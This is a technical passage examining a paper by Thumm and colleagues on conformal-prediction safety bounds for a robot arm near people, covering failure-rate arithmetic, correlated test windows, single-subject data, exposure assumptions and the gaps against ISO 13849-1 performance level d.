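The proof that this is safe assumes a fixed upper limit on the error in the person's measured position. In the 2024 experiments, a motion-tracking system provided that limit, but a network that processes camera images has no such limit. Replacing the limit with conformal spheres lets the system use ordinary cameras, but its safety guarantee then has a probability of failure.

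### From a prediction failure to contact

Thumm and colleagues define two events. A prediction failure $F$ occurs when at least one joint is outside its sphere at one of the ten predicted times. A dangerous failure $D$ occurs when the arm touches the person during a movement that the controller had approved. If every joint stays inside its sphere, an approved movement cannot touch anybody, so $D$ can only happen together with $F$. With $N_h$ control cycles per hour,

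$$\mathrm{PFH} = N_h \, P(F)\, P(D \mid F).$$

A cycle takes 4 ms, so there are $N_h$ = 3600/0.004 = 900,000 cycles per hour. Multiplying the probability that a cycle is dangerous by $N_h$ gives the average number of dangerous cycles per hour. Unlike the nine-frame rule for the robot cell, this is correct even if the cycles are strongly correlated. It probably overcounts dangerous events, though, because ten cycles share each camera image and one contact can span several cycles.

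The last factor, $P(D \mid F)$, accounts for prediction failures that do no harm. The person may be out of reach, the joint may have moved away from the arm, or the arm may have already stopped because another joint's sphere was in its way. To estimate this factor, the team took the movements on which the prediction had failed and placed them at random positions and orientations within 10 m of a simulated arm, at random moments of a recorded pick-and-place task. In 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, the arm touched the person four times.

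Four contacts correspond to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per placement. The team uses Clopper–Pearson upper limits for both probabilities, so that the final bound holds with 99.999% confidence. For the contacts, this limit is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper gives 1.3 × 10⁻² for $P(F)$, and

$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1 \times 10^{-11} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is the published bound. The 0.013 must therefore already be an upper limit, and the measured failure rate is lower.

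A failure probability of 0.013 means 11,700 failed cycles an hour, or more than three a second. If each were a dangerous failure, the system would be unusable. The bound is acceptable only because fewer than one failure in ten billion ends in contact.

Thumm and colleagues also tested three other ways of choosing the region. The first assumes the body can move in any direction from its last estimated position at up to 2 m/s, the speed limit in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. The second uses a single conformal threshold for all joints and times. The third skips the calibration and calculates the spheres by assuming that the network's own uncertainties are correct and the errors are normally distributed.

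| Region | P(F) | Contacts | Bound per hour | Median volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed limit | 0.0029 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.69 m³ |
| Conformal, single threshold | 0.00046 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.41 m³ |
| Conformal, separate thresholds | 0.013 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 m³ |
| No conformal calibration | 0.18 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 0.01 m³ |

(By the paper's formula, the inputs in the first row give 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.)

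Without calibration, the bound corresponds to a dangerous failure every 62 hours, about 17,000 times as often as with separate conformal thresholds, although predictions fail only 14 times as often. Most of the difference comes from the last factor, probably because larger spheres keep the arm further away, so a joint can leave its sphere slightly without reaching the arm. Comparing only miss rates would therefore greatly understate the benefit of calibration.

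### Correcting for overlapping windows

Each prediction uses a window of 50 poses, and the next window starts one pose later. Neighbouring windows therefore share 49 poses, and if the prediction fails in one, it will often fail in the next. Thumm and colleagues calculate the confidence limit for $P(F)$ from a smaller, *effective* sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{2L}, \qquad L = 1 + 2\sum_{l \ge 1} \rho_l,$$

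where $N$ is the number of windows and $\rho_l$ is the correlation between a failure in one window and a failure $l$ windows later. The extra factor of 2 is there because the original recordings have 50 images a second. The team splits them into two series of 25 a second, which show almost the same movement.

Suppose that 400 of 100,000 windows fail, and that the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring windows, 0.81 between windows two apart, and so on. The sum is 9 and $L$ is 19, so the 100,000 windows count as about 2,630 independent windows, with 10.5 failures among them. The measured failure rate is 0.4% either way. At the confidence level the paper uses for each factor, the upper limit on that rate is 0.5% if all windows are treated as independent and 1.3% after the correction.

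### One person's movements

The correction accounts for the similarity between neighbouring windows, but all the test windows also come from the same person. The data are from Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded movements. The team trained on five people, used a sixth for validation and calibration, and tested on a seventh. If each person counts as one trial, the test has a sample size of one. Somebody with a limp or a long coat might cause several times as many failures, and the 99.999% confidence does not account for this. Thumm and colleagues name a larger and more diverse set of movements as future work.

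The number of placements is less impressive for the same reason. The test produced only 436 prediction failures, and each appears in roughly 600 million placements. The limit of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ therefore applies only to these failures around this arm. If one failure in 1,000 were a sudden reach that ended in contact once in ten million placements, a contact rate about average for failures in the uncalibrated variant, such reaches would add 10⁻¹⁰ to $P(D \mid F)$, more than the whole limit. Even if the 436 failures were independent, which they are not, there would be a 65% chance that none of them was such a reach.

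The team also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, the maximum speed ISO 13855 assumes. This makes the comparison with the ISO model fair, but it excludes stumbles and snatching hands, which are hard to predict and leave the robot arm little time to stop. An earlier version of the paper used 1.6 m/s, from the 2010 edition of the standard, and 2% of the true joint positions lay outside the resulting region.

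Random placement also assumes that predictions fail as often close to the robot as anywhere else. Oboril and colleagues made a similar assumption about dangerous traffic situations. People near a real arm reach towards it and bend over the workpiece, and the arm can hide them from a camera. If predictions fail more often there, the true $P(D \mid F)$ is higher than the simulated one.

A monitor checks for unfamiliar images and movements. When it rejects an image, the software uses an earlier prediction instead, although Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage guarantee is not calibrated for this. The monitor removed only 2 of the 436 failures and missed the other 99.5%. Recordings from the same collection probably contain little that looks unfamiliar, so the monitor may do better in a factory, but this test provides no evidence of that.

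### How the result depends on exposure

The simulation assumes that somebody is always within 10 m of the robot and is in its path for 2.3 minutes per operating hour. The 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is just inside the range for performance level d, which runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If contacts are proportional to the time spent in the path, another seven seconds per hour would be enough to exceed the limit:

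| Time in the robot's path, per hour | Bound per hour | Numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
| 2.3 minutes | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| 20 minutes | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL b |
| 60 minutes | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | PL a |

The cameras, networks and controller are the same in every row, so a manufacturer could move the system up or down four levels just by changing the assumption about how people behave around it.

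Some dependence on exposure is legitimate, because any hourly failure rate depends on how often demands occur. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, designers now have to state the demand rate when they specify a safety function. If each visit to the robot's path lasts ten seconds, 2.3 minutes of exposure an hour amount to about 14 demands, and the bound corresponds to a probability of failure on demand of 7 × 10⁻⁸.

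However, Thumm and colleagues count only contacts. Their calculation omits cases where the controller wrongly approves a movement but the person happens to step back in time, even though the safety function has failed on that demand. ISO (2023) describes the PFH in ISO 13849-1 as a failure characteristic of the components that perform the function, whereas the figure from the simulation is closer to an accident rate. Designers also normally consider how often people are exposed when they choose the required performance level. If they accept a lower level because people rarely approach, and then use the same fact to reduce the calculated failure rate, they count the low exposure twice.

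The single-threshold variant would avoid much of this difficulty. Its bound is fifty times lower, so even with somebody in the robot's path for the whole hour it would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the range for level d. Its median region is also smaller than the ISO model's. But one in twenty of its regions exceeds 6.4 m³, compared with 0.65 m³ for separate thresholds, so the arm would probably stop more often for people who are not in danger.

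### What performance level d also requires

Thumm and colleagues do not claim to have reached performance level d, and they write that a bounded PFH is "necessary but not sufficient" for a performance level. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture, fault detection, protection against common-cause failures, and measures against systematic and software faults. Their system has a single channel without redundant hardware, so it cannot by itself meet Category 3, an architecture in which the safety function survives any single fault. The formula also excludes hardware failures. Dangerous failures caused by a frozen camera or a computer crash would add to the 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the limit leaves only 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for them.

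*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) illustrates the usual procedure with two contactors, the switches that cut a robot's power. The calculation uses the number of switching cycles a contactor survives, the fraction of its failures that are dangerous, and the share of these dangerous failures that the electronics detect (at least 99% in the reference design). It also assumes that a tenth of the dangerous failures have a cause common to both contactors. None of these quantities has an obvious counterpart for a network that mispredicts an arm movement. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for AI.

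Timing is another gap because SARA shield assumes a known upper limit on the delay between an image and the resulting position. On a powerful desktop computer, the median processing time was 66 ms, during which a hand at 2 m/s moves 13 cm. The median cannot serve as the upper limit because half of all predictions take longer, and the team lists real-time guarantees as future work.

Thumm and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot arm, and in every trial the arm stopped before the person could reach it. That set-up used a single depth camera instead of the two colour cameras in the recordings, so the bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ does not apply to it without a new test.
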